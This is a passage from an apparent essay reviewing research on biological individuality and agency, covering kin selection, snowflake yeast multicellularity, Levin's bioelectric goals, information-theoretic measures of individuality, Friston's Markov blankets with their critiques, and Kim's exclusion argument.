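Hamilton's rule expresses the same idea in terms of relatives. In the version that Bourke (2023) gives in *Conflict and conflict resolution in the major transitions*, genes for helping spread if

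*b* × *r*(siblings) > *c* × *r*(offspring),

where *b* is the number of extra siblings the helper raises, *c* is the number of its own offspring it gives up, and *r* is relatedness. In a clone both values of *r* are 1, so a cell can give up reproduction entirely if more than one extra relative survives for each descendant it loses. This explanation doesn't compete with the one about groups. Gardner points out that they are two ways of dividing the same covariance between a trait and fitness.

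Insects in a colony are less closely related than cells in a body, so their interests conflict more. Honeybee workers don't mate, but they can lay unfertilized eggs, which develop into males. A worker's relatedness to her own son is 1/2, compared with 1/4 for a son of the queen, so she would gain by replacing the queen's sons with her own. But the queen mates with many males, so most workers are half-sisters, and a worker's relatedness to a half-sister's son is only 1/8. She therefore does better if the queen's sons survive than if other workers' sons do, and workers eat one another's eggs, a behavior biologists call worker policing. Policing makes laying eggs much less worthwhile, so most workers work for the colony instead.

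Bodies contain similar conflicts. A mitochondrion that copies itself quickly and supplies little energy will spread inside its cell, even though this harms the cell. In most animals only the mother passes on mitochondria, so two competing lineages rarely meet in the same cell.

Biologists disagree about how much such controls contributed to the transitions. Jacobus Boomsma, whose work Bourke reviews, thinks the controls came later. In his account, transitions begin in closed families founded by a pair that stays together for life. A helper is then as closely related to its siblings as to its own offspring, so there is no conflict to resolve.

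Bourke accepts this for the first multicellular organisms, because the cells of a small clone have identical genetic interests, but he doesn't accept it for insect colonies. While the founding queen lives, a daughter may lose nothing by raising siblings. If the queen dies, the daughter is more closely related to her own future offspring than to a sister's, so sisters have a reason to compete to replace the queen. This seems right, and it means equal relatedness at the start doesn't guarantee that a colony will stay free of conflict.

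### Snowflake yeast

The natural transitions happened too long ago to observe, but Ratcliff, Denison and colleagues (2012), in *Experimental evolution of multicellularity*, reproduced the first steps of one in the laboratory. They grew ten genetically identical populations of baker's yeast, which normally lives as single cells, in shaken tubes. Once a day they let the tubes stand for 45 minutes and transferred only the bottom hundredth of the liquid to fresh food. After a week, they spun the yeast gently in a centrifuge for ten seconds instead of letting the tubes stand. Clumps sink faster than single cells, so this favored clumps.

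After 60 transfers, branching clusters that resembled snowflakes dominated all ten populations. They were 34% fitter than single cells under these conditions, but probably about 10% less fit without selection for sinking. The clusters form because new cells fail to separate from their mother cells. According to *Origins of multicellular evolvability in snowflake yeast*, losing the function of a single gene, *ACE2*, is enough to cause this.

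The same growth pattern limits conflict among cells without the yeast having to evolve any policing. When a branch breaks off, all its cells descend from the one at its base, so each new cluster has in effect passed through a single-cell stage.

Clusters also had a life cycle that single yeast cells lack. They had to reach a minimum size before they released any branches, and each branch was less than half the size of its parent. To find out whether selection could act on this cycle, Ratcliff and colleagues started nine populations from one that already formed snowflakes, and gave three of them 5 minutes to settle, three 15 minutes and three 25 minutes. After 35 transfers, clusters under the strictest regime (5 minutes) grew to more than twice their previous size before reproducing. Size at reproduction is a trait of clusters here, since single cells don't release branches.

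Some cells also began to die in a way that seemed to help the cluster. Large clusters sink quickly but grow slowly, and they can offset the slow growth by releasing more and smaller branches. Ratcliff and colleagues found that in branches containing dead cells, 76% of the cells at the break points were dead, compared with an expected 6%. Breaking clusters by hand didn't kill cells, so the deaths more likely caused the breaks than resulted from them. When they used a chemical to raise the share of dying cells from 0.2% to 2.7%, the released branches fell from about 40% of their parents' size to less than 30%.

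Ratcliff and colleagues call this a simple division of labor, in which some cells die and others reproduce. Among clusters of the same strain, size and death rate were unrelated, so larger size doesn't automatically bring more death. But the lineages that evolved to settle fastest also evolved the highest death rates, which suggests that selection favored the combination.

The importance of the single-cell stage was still only a plausible explanation, because snowflake yeast had not been compared with yeast that formed clusters another way. *Evolutionary consequences of nascent multicellular life cycles* (Pentz, MacGillivray and colleagues, 2023) compared 20 populations of snowflake yeast with 20 of "floc" yeast, whose free cells stick to any other cells they meet. The two kinds started with the same genes apart from the changes that made them clump. After 24 weeks of selection for both growth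 and sinking, the researchers made the evolved yeast compete with its ancestors.

| | Increase in settling speed | Fitness gain during growth | Fitness gain during settling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Snowflake | 1.3-fold | 5.5% | 28% |
| Floc | 12-fold | 24% | 3% (not significant) |

The floc yeast became far better at sinking, but this gave it almost no competitive advantage because its clumps also picked up ancestral cells, which reached the bottom just as quickly. Selection therefore favored individual cells that grew fast, whereas in snowflake yeast it acted mostly on clusters.

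A single-cell stage also has a disadvantage. A useful new mutation in snowflake yeast is confined to a few clusters, which may all be lost by chance, while in floc yeast it can spread across many clumps. Pentz and colleagues found evidence of more random genetic change in the snowflake yeast. Their result still fits the natural record, in which multicellular life has evolved more than 50 times, but its most complex forms, such as animals and land plants, all develop clonally.

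In a longer experiment, Bozdag, Zamani-Dahaj and colleagues selected snowflake yeast for larger size over 600 days, or about 3,000 generations (*De novo evolution of macroscopic multicellularity*, 2023). In all five populations that couldn't use oxygen, clusters became visible to the naked eye. Their average radius rose from 16 to 434 micrometers, and the estimated number of cells per cluster rose from about 100 to 450,000. Clusters in populations that used oxygen stayed microscopic, probably because oxygen doesn't easily reach the inside of a large cluster.

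Large clusters normally break under the strain of their own growth. The yeast first evolved longer cells, which packed together more loosely. It then evolved branches that wrapped around one another, so a cluster held together even after some of its bonds broke. The material went from weaker than gelatin to as tough as wood. To check that these clusters weren't small ones stuck together, Bozdag and colleagues grew red and green versions of one strain in the same tube. All 70 clusters they examined were a single color.

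Tong, Datta and colleagues (2025) continued to follow the experiment. Yeast with two sets of chromosomes evolved to have four within the first 50 days and kept the extra sets for the next 950.

The transition isn't complete by Maynard Smith and Szathmáry's criterion. When Ratcliff and colleagues used enzymes to separate a cluster into cells, each cell grew into a new cluster, so the cells didn't yet depend on the whole.

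### An organism as a matter of cooperation

The yeast was on its way to becoming an organism, but biologists disagree about what it would need to qualify as one. In *Problems of multi-species organisms*, Queller and Strassmann (2016) define an organism as a unit whose parts cooperate a great deal and have very little conflict. A malaria parasite and its host interact constantly, but they aren't an organism under this definition because each has adaptations that thwart the other.

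Under this definition, an organism can include more than one species. Queller and Strassmann discuss a crustacean that destroys a fish's tongue, attaches itself to the stump and was once thought to work as a replacement tongue. They imagine a fish whose organs have all been replaced by other species, and ask whether it would still be an organism. The real fish and crustacean are not an organism together. The crustacean stunts the fish's growth and damages its tissues, and the two reproduce separately, so neither benefits much when the other reproduces.

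An aphid and the *Buchnera* bacteria inside its cells qualify as a larger individual. The bacteria make nutrients that the aphid can't get from its food, and they pass to the next generation only through its eggs, so they can't leave descendants unless the aphid does. An animal and its gut microbes usually don't qualify. The microbes help with digestion, but most can move between hosts and compete with one another inside them.

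Queller and Strassmann's *Beyond society* (2009) had already listed traits that an organism can lack, including physical contact between its parts, high relatedness and development from one cell. So the single-cell stage that helped the snowflakes is a common cause of low conflict, but it isn't part of the definition of an organism. This separates the question of whether something is an organism from the question of how it became one.

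Cooperation and conflict both come in degrees, so *Some theoretical insights into the hologenome theory of evolution* concludes that a unit can be more or less of an organism. A honeybee colony with effective policing is more of an organism than one in which many workers lay eggs. Cooperation and conflict can also vary separately. For example, trees of the same clone that stand far apart might have no conflict simply because they don't interact, which means they don't cooperate either.

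*Contextual organismality* objects that placing a group at one point on these scales treats the group as unchanging. Bacteria that help a host when food is scarce may harm it when food is plentiful, so we may need to specify the conditions before saying to what degree the pair is an organism. The definition can accommodate this variation, which is a reason to measure more often.

A harder problem is deciding who has to benefit. When a worker bee dies defending the hive, or a yeast cell dies at a break point, its relatives pass on the genes behind the sacrifice. Lee and colleagues' welfare gap had a similar ambiguity, because an agent could gain from joining a group while one of its parts lost. Biologists decide who benefits by counting genetic success, which is a good guide to what will evolve but doesn't establish whether a cell or a body pursues anything during its own lifetime.

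### Goals of cells and bodies

Michael Levin, a developmental biologist at Tufts University, thinks that cells, tissues and whole bodies each pursue goals at their own scale. A cell keeps its internal chemistry within certain limits. A group of cells can work toward a much larger goal, such as building a limb of the right shape, even though no single cell needs a limb. If a salamander loses a leg, for example, its cells grow a new one and stop when it is complete.

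In *The Computational Boundary of a "Self"* (2019), Levin compares agents by what he later called their cognitive light cone, the extent in space and time of the goals they can pursue. A bacterium's goals concern the sugar around it over the next few minutes. A dog can care about its territory but probably not about what will happen in the next town a month from now. People can work for events on the other side of the world or after their deaths. The measure doesn't include how far a system's effects reach, which can be far even without goals, as when a volcano cools the whole planet.

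On this view, cells become parts of a larger agent when their light cones merge, and Levin thinks this often happens through electrical signals. All cells maintain a voltage across their membranes, and many are connected to their neighbors by gap junctions, small channels that let charged particles and other small molecules pass directly between cells. A cell can recognize a chemical signal from outside as foreign, but it registers a change that comes through a gap junction as a change in its own state. Connected cells can't easily keep their information separate, so they respond to conditions across the tissue, and a cell that harms its neighbor is soon affected too.

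Levin's best-known evidence comes from planarians, small flatworms that can regrow a whole body from a piece. When Durant, Levin and colleagues (2017) cut off the heads and tails of worms and briefly exposed the middle pieces to octanol, which blocks gap junctions, about a quarter of the pieces grew a head at each end. Most of the others looked normal. The researchers later cut the normal-looking worms again, this time in plain water, and about a quarter of the pieces grew two heads, though no one had edited the worms' genes. Earlier work in Levin's laboratory, also without gene editing, had found that two-headed worms keep producing two-headed worms when cut again.

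Levin interprets this as a change in a stored goal, with the cells still repairing the body but toward a different shape. The experiments show that something other than the DNA sequence carries information about the shape from one round of regrowth to the next. They are weaker evidence that this information represents a goal, because any system with two stable states can hold on to a change, as a light switch does. Other biologists have produced two-headed worms by silencing the gene for β-catenin, a protein involved in determining which end becomes the head, so voltage is only one influence on the outcome.

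Levin applies the same idea to cancer. If a cell loses its electrical connection to its neighbors, its light cone shrinks back to the size of a single cell. The cell then treats the rest of the body as its surroundings, and divides and migrates much as its free-living ancestors did. Levin attributes this behavior to a smaller self rather than to greater selfishness.

Some of the evidence comes from frog tadpoles. Blackiston, Levin and colleagues (2011) used a drug to change the voltage of a scattered population of cells. The tadpoles' pigment cells then multiplied, took on an abnormal branching shape and invaded other tissues, even though the animals had no cancer-causing mutation. Chernet and Levin (2013) gave embryos human cancer genes, which led to tumor-like growths. Significantly fewer growths formed when they also added ion channels that kept the cells' voltage closer to normal.

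So an abnormal voltage can produce cancer-like behavior, and correcting the voltage can partly prevent it. But the first experiment doesn't fit very well with the idea that cells behave this way because they have lost contact with the rest of the body. The pigment cells became cancer-like because they received the wrong signal, carried by the chemical serotonin, from other cells whose voltage the drug had changed.

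### Does flexibility have to start at the bottom?

Levin's picture suggests that a body adapts well because its parts adapt too. Bennett (2024) tries to prove a general version of this in *Are Biological Systems More Intelligent Than Artificial Intelligence?* He imagines a swarm of drones controlled by one leader, which can no longer coordinate if the leader crashes. The swarm can survive many losses if each drone instead coordinates with those around it.

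Bennett describes a system as a stack of layers, such as cells, organs and organism. Each layer has a finite vocabulary of conditions that may or may not hold, and a policy fixes some of them. The weakness of a policy is the number of ways to add further conditions that are compatible with it, including adding none, so a weaker policy leaves more options open. Each way supplies at most one item in the vocabulary of the layer above.

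Suppose the policy of a layer of cells has a weakness of 3. The organ above then has at most three items in its vocabulary, and since a statement about the organ is some set of these items, there are at most 2³ = 8 statements. If the cells' policy had a weakness of only 1, there would be at most two. In general, if *W* is the weakness of the policy at one layer and *W*′ is the greatest weakness that any correct policy can have at the next, then

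*W*′ ≤ 2^*W*.

Bennett calls this the Law of the Stack. He uses it to argue that biological systems adapt more efficiently than current AI systems, whose software changes while the hardware stays fixed.

The theorem is correct but too loose to support that comparison by itself. The limit on the higher layer doubles with each extra option in the lower one, so a weakness of 20 in the lower layer allows a weakness of more than a million in the higher one. Weakness also measures how much a policy leaves open, not whether the layer can learn. A processor's fixed instructions, for example, permit an enormous number of programs. To show that fixed hardware holds AI back, we would need evidence that existing systems come near the limit.

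Bennett also uses the framework to describe a breakdown that he likens to cancer. Suppose one cell can follow policy A or B, a second can follow B or C, and a third can follow B or D. They can act together only if they all follow B. If a harsh environment or a rule imposed from above excludes B, each cell can still act, but the three no longer have a policy in common. Any activity that continues must come from a smaller group, which Bennett calls a splinter.

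Bennett says that this resembles cancer only by analogy, and the match with Levin's account is imperfect. In Levin's account, cells act independently because the body has too little influence on them, whereas in Bennett's they do so because they are under too many constraints. The remedy would therefore be to reconnect the cells in Levin's account and to relax the constraints on them in Bennett's.

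### Functions or goals?

Many biologists would accept the results of all these experiments and still deny that cells have goals. A heart's function is to pump blood, but it doesn't want to pump. Similarly, natural selection may have favored cells whose responses to injury rebuild a head, without any cell or tissue having that goal. *A Matter of Time* (López-Díaz and Gershenson, 2026) cites a related complaint by DiFrisco and Gawne (2025), that "agency" can't be tested by experiment and is often a label for behavior we don't yet understand.

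Levin replies that it can be tested by whether thinking in terms of goals helps us predict and control the system. In *Technological Approach to Mind Everywhere* (2022), he ranks systems by how we can best change what they do. We have to alter the parts of a mechanical clock, but we only need to reset a thermostat's target temperature. We can train a dog and give a person reasons. If altering a worm's voltage pattern makes its cells build a different body, without our directing each cell, then the worm's tissues rank at least as high as the thermostat. This is close to Dennett's position, and he and Levin defended it together in the essay *Cognition All the Way Down* (2020).

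In Levin's strongest examples, cells or organs reach the same result by unusual means, where a fixed list of movements would have failed. His laboratory disrupted the faces of tadpoles so that eyes, jaws and nostrils were in the wrong places. The organs moved along abnormal paths, and most of the tadpoles still became frogs with largely normal faces. In the 1940s, Gerhard Fankhauser bred newts with extra sets of chromosomes, which made their cells much larger. Several cells normally form the wall of a kidney tubule, but when the cells were big enough, a single cell bent around to form the tubule.

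These examples show that tissues correct errors, which we might overlook if we only described their functions. Whether correcting errors is enough for agency depends on the definition. A flatworm may fail Kenton and colleagues' test, as a thermostat does, because its cells keep building a second head even though it doesn't benefit the worm. By that standard, the adaptive system is the evolutionary process that produced the worm's way of regrowing, and Levin's term "goal" is broader than Kenton and colleagues' "agent".

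López-Díaz and Gershenson propose to replace the yes-or-no question with four separate conditions:

- autonomy, in which a system rebuilds the structures that keep it going, as a cell rebuilds its membrane;
- goal-directedness, in which it tends to maintain the conditions for its own survival;
- agency, in which it uses some internal anticipation of the future to adjust how it deals with its surroundings;
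- open-endedness, in which it can change the range of things it is able to sense, do and need.

One approach starts from a diagram of how a cell makes and maintains itself, and deletes relations from it to get the diagrams of simpler systems. One system ranks below another if we can get its diagram by deleting relations from the other's. If each system has a relation the other lacks, the two can't be ranked, so it makes no sense to ask which is more of an agent. A flame and a thermostat both return to a steady state after a disturbance, but neither rebuilds the structures that produce this return in the way a cell does, and a user sets the thermostat's target.

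This separates claims that Levin's single measure combines. A piece of flatworm rebuilds itself, so there is a good case that it is autonomous. It is less clearly goal-directed once it grows a second head, because the shape it restores is no longer the one that best helps it survive. López-Díaz and Gershenson require anticipation for agency, and the octanol experiment does not show that the worm anticipates anything. An experimenter might test for anticipation by giving the worm a reliable warning of a coming change and seeing whether its tissues prepare before the change arrives.

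## Can an individual be told from its surroundings by measurement?

Biologists agree on where a flatworm ends, even when they disagree about whether it has goals. In *The information theory of individuality*, Krakauer, Bertschinger and colleagues (2020) imagine visitors to another planet who don't know where its organisms end. The visitors can measure chemical concentrations, or how often some behavior occurs, but they don't know which measurements belong together. Krakauer and colleagues want a way to find the individuals from such measurements, without looking for membranes, genes or reproduction.

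"The Information Theory of Individuality" proposes that an individual carries information about itself from the past into the future. If measuring a set of things today helps us predict the same measurements tomorrow, that set is a candidate for being an individual.

### What carries over

They measure uncertainty by entropy, H, which is one bit for a fair coin and zero for a coin that always lands heads. The mutual information between two variables is the amount by which learning one reduces our uncertainty about the other:

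I(R; S) = H(R) − H(R | S),

where the vertical bar means "given".

Suppose we divide our measurements into a system, with state S, and its environment, with state E, and call the system's next state S′. We can split what S and E together reveal about S′ in two ways:

I(S′; S, E) = I(S′; S) + I(S′; E | S)

I(S′; S, E) = I(S′; E) + I(S′; S | E).

The first line credits the system with everything it can predict alone and leaves the rest to the environment. The second does the reverse. Krakauer and colleagues take three measures from these lines:

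- organismal individuality, A∗ = I(S′; S), is how well the system's state predicts its next state by itself;
- colonial individuality, A = I(S′; S | E), is how much the system's state adds once we know the environment;
- environmental determination, nC = I(S′; E | S), is how much the environment adds once we know the system.

The first two give different results even for a system as simple as a lamp. The lamp starts on or off with equal probability, and each minute a child presses its button with probability 1/2. The lamp is the system and the button is the environment, except in the last row, where the environment is a sign that always shows whether the lamp is on.

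| Lamp | A∗ | A | nC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores the button and stays as it is | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Switches over at each press | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Is on for the minute after a press, otherwise off | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Stays as it is, beside a matching sign | 1 | 0 | 0 |

If the lamp that switches over is on now, it is equally likely to be on or off in a minute, so A∗ is zero. But if we know whether the child pressed the button, the lamp's present state determines its next one, so A is one bit. With the matching sign, the lamp's present state perfectly predicts its next one, but adds nothing for someone who has read the sign.

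The difference A∗ − A compares the information about the next state that the system and environment share with the information available only from the two together. Krakauer and colleagues associate the first kind with organisms, which have come to match their environment through evolution or learning, and the second with microbes and other groups that regulate themselves through constant interaction with their environment. High environmental determination would fit a whirl in a heated fluid, which lasts only as long as the fluid is heated.

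These labels are less reliable than the formulas. In a 2014 version of *The Information Theory of Individuality*, Krakauer, Bertschinger and colleagues expected single organisms to score highly on A and colonies on A∗ − A, but by 2020 A had become the colonial measure. A lamp with a push button also gets the highest possible score for colonial individuality, so a high score isn't enough to identify a colony.

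### Nested and overlapping individuals

Krakauer and colleagues suggest finding a boundary by moving variables from the environment into the system and seeing how the scores change. For the lamp that switches over, adding the button to the system raises A∗ from zero to one bit and lowers nC from one bit to zero. This is a good reason to count the lamp and button together.

But suppose we add a second lamp, from another house, whose state doesn't depend on its own button. A∗ rises to two bits, although the two lamps are unrelated. Krakauer and colleagues show that neither A∗ nor A ever falls as the system grows, so these measures can't set exact boundaries. Doing so would require a penalty for size, and the researchers don't choose one.

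Because there is no single best boundary, candidates don't exclude one another. A cell, the organ that contains it and the whole animal can all score well. Individuals can also overlap. A virus reproduces only by using its host cell's machinery, so an active virus includes much of the cell, which is also part of the host. A human body has roughly 30 trillion human cells and 37 trillion microbes, and we can score it with or without the microbes. The scores are in bits, so one candidate can be more of an individual than another.

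*Information dynamics and the emergence of high-order individuality in ecosystems* (Rajpal, von Stengel and colleagues, 2025) applied the organismal measure to a simulated ecosystem of 1,024 possible species, which help or harm one another at random. A species reproduces faster when the species around it help it, and offspring sometimes mutate into a different species. The researchers ran the model 10,000 times at each of several mutation rates and scored up to 10,000 combinations of species for each group size, adjusting the scores for size.

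At low mutation rates, groups of three to nine species scored higher than single species, and groups of five or six scored highest. At rates of 0.042 and 0.045, single species scored highest. Above about 0.05 no population lasted, so neither groups nor single species had any individuality left. In a version where every species affected every other equally, no organization larger than a pair appeared, which suggests that the high scores depend on which species help or harm which others.

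Rajpal and colleagues see this as evidence that selection acts on groups of species, but they measured how well a group's past predicts its future. Groups that last may well be the ones that remain after others collapse, but they don't leave descendant groups as the yeast clusters did. The groups also overlap heavily, because 1,024 species can't fill 10,000 separate groups of six.

Researchers have also applied information measures to living cells. *Community First Theory* (2026) describes a population of genetically identical *Tetrahymena*, a single-celled animal-like organism. Some cells' movements were coupled to those of others, while other cells were closed off, meaning that their surroundings added little information about what they did next. The paper places the population between a society and an organism, whereas relatedness alone would have classed it as a clone with no conflict.

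### Telling copies apart

Measuring information can't show whether exact copies are separate individuals. *Individuality from information and intervention* (Doubrovinski, 2026) studies cellular automata, grids of cells that change by a fixed rule. Under the parity rule, a cell turns black if an odd number of its four neighbors were black. A square pattern then splits into four copies that move apart. The other three copies can be predicted perfectly from any one of them, so nothing in their contents shows that there are four individuals rather than one.

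Doubrovinski tells copies apart by intervening. If we change some cells in one copy, the disturbance affects that copy's future but need not affect the others. An individual is a line of regions whose contents change by only a few bits per step. Each region must also pass such disturbances on to the next. Lines can split, merge and contain one another.

This may answer the puzzle about Kongō Gumi, the ancient Japanese company. Its contents can change completely over time, as long as each step is small and what happens to the company in one year affects it in the next. The limit on the size of a step is a matter of choice, so Doubrovinski varies it and treats a split as more definite if it persists over a wider range of limits. For the parity rule, that range grows with the square of the pattern's width.

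Doubrovinski also proves that two systems can have identical histories and still contain different individuals. So visitors to another planet could not always identify the individuals there just by watching, however long they stayed.

### Starting from the boundary

Karl Friston, a neuroscientist at University College London, starts from the boundary instead. A Markov blanket is a set of variables b that makes an inside i and an outside x statistically independent:

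p(i, x | b) = p(i | b) × p(x | b).

Once we know the state of a system's Markov blanket, learning about the inside tells us nothing more about the outside. For a bacterium, the blanket might consist of the receptors that detect sugar and the tails it swims with. Kirchhoff, Parr and colleagues (2018), in *The Markov blankets of life*, divide a blanket into sensory states, like those of the receptors, which the inside doesn't influence, and active states, like those of the tails, which the outside doesn't influence.

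In *Life as we know it*, Friston (2013) argues that we should expect blankets wherever forces act only over short distances, because distant things then affect each other only through what lies between them. He also argues that, because of the blanket, the inside will appear to infer what is happening outside.

In the bacterium, for example, the inner chemistry and the sugar outside are independent once we know the state of the blanket. Otherwise they are related, because both vary with the blanket. A certain inner state usually occurs when the bacterium's receptors are full, and so when sugar is plentiful. We can therefore treat that inner state as representing a probability distribution over the amount of sugar outside, and in that sense we might call it a belief.

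Free energy measures how good such a belief is. If s is what the system senses and q is its belief about the outside, then

F = −log p(s) + KL(q ‖ p(x | s)).

The first term is the surprise, which is large when the system senses something it rarely senses. The second is the divergence introduced earlier, which measures how far the belief is from the best one available. The divergence is never negative, so free energy is never less than surprise.

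Suppose a lizard's model assigns a probability of 0.8 to feeling warm and 0.2 to feeling cold. The lizard feels cold, which has a surprise of 1.61. The best estimate of the probability that a cloud has covered the sun is now 0.9, but the lizard's estimate is 0.5. This error adds 0.51, for a free energy of 2.12. The lizard can reduce this to 1.61 by correcting its belief, but to go lower it has to change what it feels. If it moves to a warm rock, the surprise falls to 0.22.

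This is active inference, the theory Ngo started from. For the lizard, expecting warmth and wanting it are the same thing. An agent that plans ahead also considers what it would learn from each action, so it may explore before it settles down.

A researcher can build an agent that minimizes free energy, just as other researchers build agents that maximize expected utility. The free energy principle is the much stronger claim that anything with a lasting blanket can be described as such an agent, even if no one designed it that way.

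### Blankets within blankets

Kirchhoff and colleagues apply the principle at every level, from the parts of a cell to organisms and their social surroundings. Each level has a blanket made up of smaller things that have their own blankets. *Active Inference for Physical AI Agents* (2026) explains how two agents could combine into one. When they interact only through their blankets, the parts that face each other become internal to the pair, and the parts that face outward become the pair's blanket. A simulation in *On Markov blankets and hierarchical self-organisation* showed that blankets of blankets can form among simple units that are like cells only by analogy.

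This seems to give Kulveit the single type of object he wanted, with beliefs and goals at each level. But we can't tell from it what the group will believe or want. In *As One and Many*, Waade, Olesen and colleagues (2025) tried to find out by treating a simulated group like a participant in a psychology experiment.

The group played a gambling machine with three arms, one of which paid out 80% of the time and the others 20%. One member passed the results to between 4 and 100 active inference agents, which each chose an arm, and a last member turned their choices into the group's action. Waade and colleagues then fitted the model of a single active inference agent to the group's play. They estimated one number, α, which measures how reliably an agent takes the option it considers best.

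At first the last member picked each arm with a probability equal to that arm's share of the votes. This is the random-dictator rule, since it amounts to following one randomly drawn vote. When all the voters had the same α, the group had that α too, as expected, because it doesn't matter whose vote is drawn when the members are identical. When α varied between members, the group's α rose with their average, but more slowly.

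The other two experiments changed the result much more. When the group always took the most popular arm, it became far more decisive than its members. For example, if each of 100 members picks the best arm 60% of the time, the best arm will almost always win. When the members wanted different outcomes, the group's α was low. Waade and colleagues estimated only α, so the members' disagreement could show up only as indecision in the group, even if every member knew exactly what it wanted.

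A group of active inference agents can behave like one such agent, but its character depends on the voting rule as well as on the members. The experiments are weaker evidence that the group *is* an agent, because Waade and colleagues put the Markov blanket in place by hand and didn't compare their model with any other kind. An earlier attempt, *Spin glass systems as collective active inference* (2022), found an exact match between a collective of specially designed agents and a larger system that performs a form of inference. The match no longer held after simple changes to the agents or to how they interacted.

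### What does a school of fish believe?

A group can look as if it is making inferences even when its members aren't. Golden shiners are small fish that prefer shade, but a single shiner can't sense in which direction the water gets darker. *Collective Sensing as Emergent Bayesian Inference* (Heins, 2026) simulates fish that swim more slowly in darker water and otherwise stay with their neighbors. The school still finds the shade.

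If one fish is slower than another, the water on its side is probably darker. Comparing two fish shows only how the light changes along the line between them, and adding a third fish off that line shows how it changes in the other direction. Heins combined the speeds and positions into a probability distribution over the direction and steepness of the change, and proposed treating this distribution as the school's belief.

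In schools of 64 fish, the estimated direction closely matched the true direction at the school's center, with an average cosine of 0.97, where 1 is perfect agreement. In schools of 256, the average cosine fell to 0.54 because a large school covers water where the light changes in different directions. Shuffling the speeds among nearby fish removed nearly all the accuracy, so the estimate depends on which fish are slow.

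The estimates were also too confident in larger schools. At 128 fish, the squared errors were about three times as large as the distribution implied. Heins says it would count against the account if the uncertainty didn't track the actual error, if the errors in direction were systematic, or if the account failed to predict how the school turns when conditions change. By the first criterion, the overconfidence already counts against at least this version of the model.

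It is less clear that the belief belongs to the school, because Heins calculated it from outside, using the position and speed of every fish. Heins accepts that a direct test would require finding physical quantities in the school that correspond to the belief and checking that they change as the theory predicts.

### A boundary in the model or in the world?

Jelle Bruineberg and colleagues raise the same difficulty about blankets in general. According to *The empire strikes back* (2021), they argue that the literature confuses two kinds of blanket. "Pearl blankets", named after the computer scientist Judea Pearl, belong to a scientist's statistical model. "Friston blankets" are supposed to be real boundaries between a thing and its surroundings. A forecaster might find that once we know Wednesday's weather, Tuesday's gives no further information about Thursday's. Wednesday's weather is then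 a blanket in the forecaster's model, but it isn't a real boundary around anything.

In *The empire strikes back*, Maxwell Ramstead answers that the two kinds of blanket are the same concept, applied to static data in one case and to systems that change over time in the other. He also argues that we can use the free energy principle to model things without claiming that the blankets really exist. That seems reasonable, but then finding a blanket no longer shows that we have discovered an individual. We still have to ask, as Dennett does, whether the description lets us predict anything we couldn't predict without it.

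A second objection is that the mathematics doesn't work as stated. Kirchhoff and colleagues' simplest example is a pair of pendulum clocks hanging from one beam, which they treat as the blanket between them. Christiaan Huygens noticed in the seventeenth century that such clocks end up swinging in opposite directions, with the beam almost still. Someone who sees a still beam and one pendulum on the left can infer that the other is on the right. So although the clocks affect each other only through the beam, they aren't independent given its present state.

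Martin Biehl, Felix Pollock and Ryota Kanai examine Friston's 2013 argument line by line in *A Technical Critique of Some Parts of the Free Energy Principle* (2020). They show that different papers define the Markov blanket in ways that aren't equivalent, and they give counterexamples to the step from having a blanket to appearing to perform inference. Their criticism doesn't apply to agents built to minimize free energy.

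Defenders of the principle have since reformulated it. *Dynamic Markov Blanket Detection for Macroscopic Physics Discovery* (2025) argues that several objections disappear if we consider whole histories instead of momentary states. Two pen friends illustrate why this could help. They are independent given their complete correspondence, provided that nothing else ever connected them, but not given only their latest letter, because both remember earlier ones. The paper also acknowledges other complaints, including that many systems seem to have several blankets and that finding one in real data depends on the modeler's choices.

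Raja and colleagues object that some interesting systems have no blanket, so the principle can't apply to everything. *One person's modus ponens* (2022) replies that as the number of variables grows, nearly every system has an approximate blanket, which allows some leakage. A "blanket index" measures the leakage, with zero meaning no leakage. This reply defends the principle's scope but makes the principle less useful for finding individuals. If nearly every system has an approximate blanket, we need a limit on how much leakage is acceptable, and the definition doesn't set one.

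### Persistent things and agents

Kirchhoff and colleagues don't think their clocks are autonomous. They call what the clocks do "mere" active inference and reserve "adaptive" active inference for systems that can compare the likely results of different actions. For example, an animal that can't swim keeps away from a riverbank without having to fall in first. The distinction is sensible, but it depends on whether the system models its future, and having a Markov blanket isn't enough to show that it does.

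López-Díaz and Gershenson similarly object that pendulums, power grids and candles can be described as staying near a steady state, just as organisms can. They would first apply their own test of autonomy, and they treat Markov blankets only as a modeling tool.

Krakauer and colleagues make a weaker claim, because they set out to find individuals, which need not be agents. But their measures may not separate living things from nonliving ones. A rock's shape today predicts its shape tomorrow very well, so in a survey of differently shaped rocks, each would score well. Krakauer and colleagues say that an individual also needs a way to correct errors, as a body does when it keeps its temperature steady, but none of their three measures tests for this.

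A candle flame corrects errors, since it returns to its shape after a draft, but it fails Kenton and colleagues' test for agents. Suppose a sprinkler goes off whenever the flame is tall. The flame will grow just as tall every time we relight the candle, while a person who had been soaked once would trim the wick.

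## Does the whole do anything that its parts do not?

When a person trims a wick, we say the person did it. But the hand moved because muscle cells contracted, and they contracted because nerve cells sent them signals. If the cells' activity was enough to move the hand, it is hard to see what was left for the person to do.

The philosopher Jaegwon Kim turned this worry into what is now called the exclusion argument. He was mostly concerned with minds and brains, but the argument applies to any whole with parts:

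- the state of the parts fixes the state of the whole, so the whole can't change unless some part does;
- the state of the parts is enough to cause whatever happens next;
- an event doesn't normally have two separate causes that are each enough to produce it, as when two bullets hit someone at once.

It seems to follow that the whole causes nothing that its parts don't already cause. By the same reasoning, cells would cause nothing that their molecules don't, and so on down. The neuroscientist Erik Hoel points out in *Causal Emergence 2.0* (2025) that every science outside microphysics assumes this conclusion is false.

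One reply to Kim's argument is to deny that the parts are enough to cause what the whole does. McKenzie (2025), in *Emergence*, calls a property of a whole emergent if the individual parts don't have it. A piece of gold is shiny, for example, but a gold atom isn't. Philosophers usually call emergence weak if the new property follows from the parts and their interactions, even if nobody could work it out in practice, and strong if it doesn't follow even in principle. Strong emergence would defeat Kim's argument, but the atoms in a hand might then have to move in ways that the laws for atoms don't allow, and there is no accepted example of this. Weak emergence is common, but it doesn't answer Kim, because the parts still seem to cause everything the whole does.

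Potter and Mitchell (2022), in *Naturalising Agent Causation*, reply by asking what would have happened if the details had been different. A nerve cell typically fires if enough signals reach it within a short time. If one signal had arrived slightly earlier, the cell would still have fired. The firing therefore depends on whether enough signals arrived, not on their exact pattern. Dennett made a similar point about the broker, whose order would have had the same effect if placed with different finger movements.

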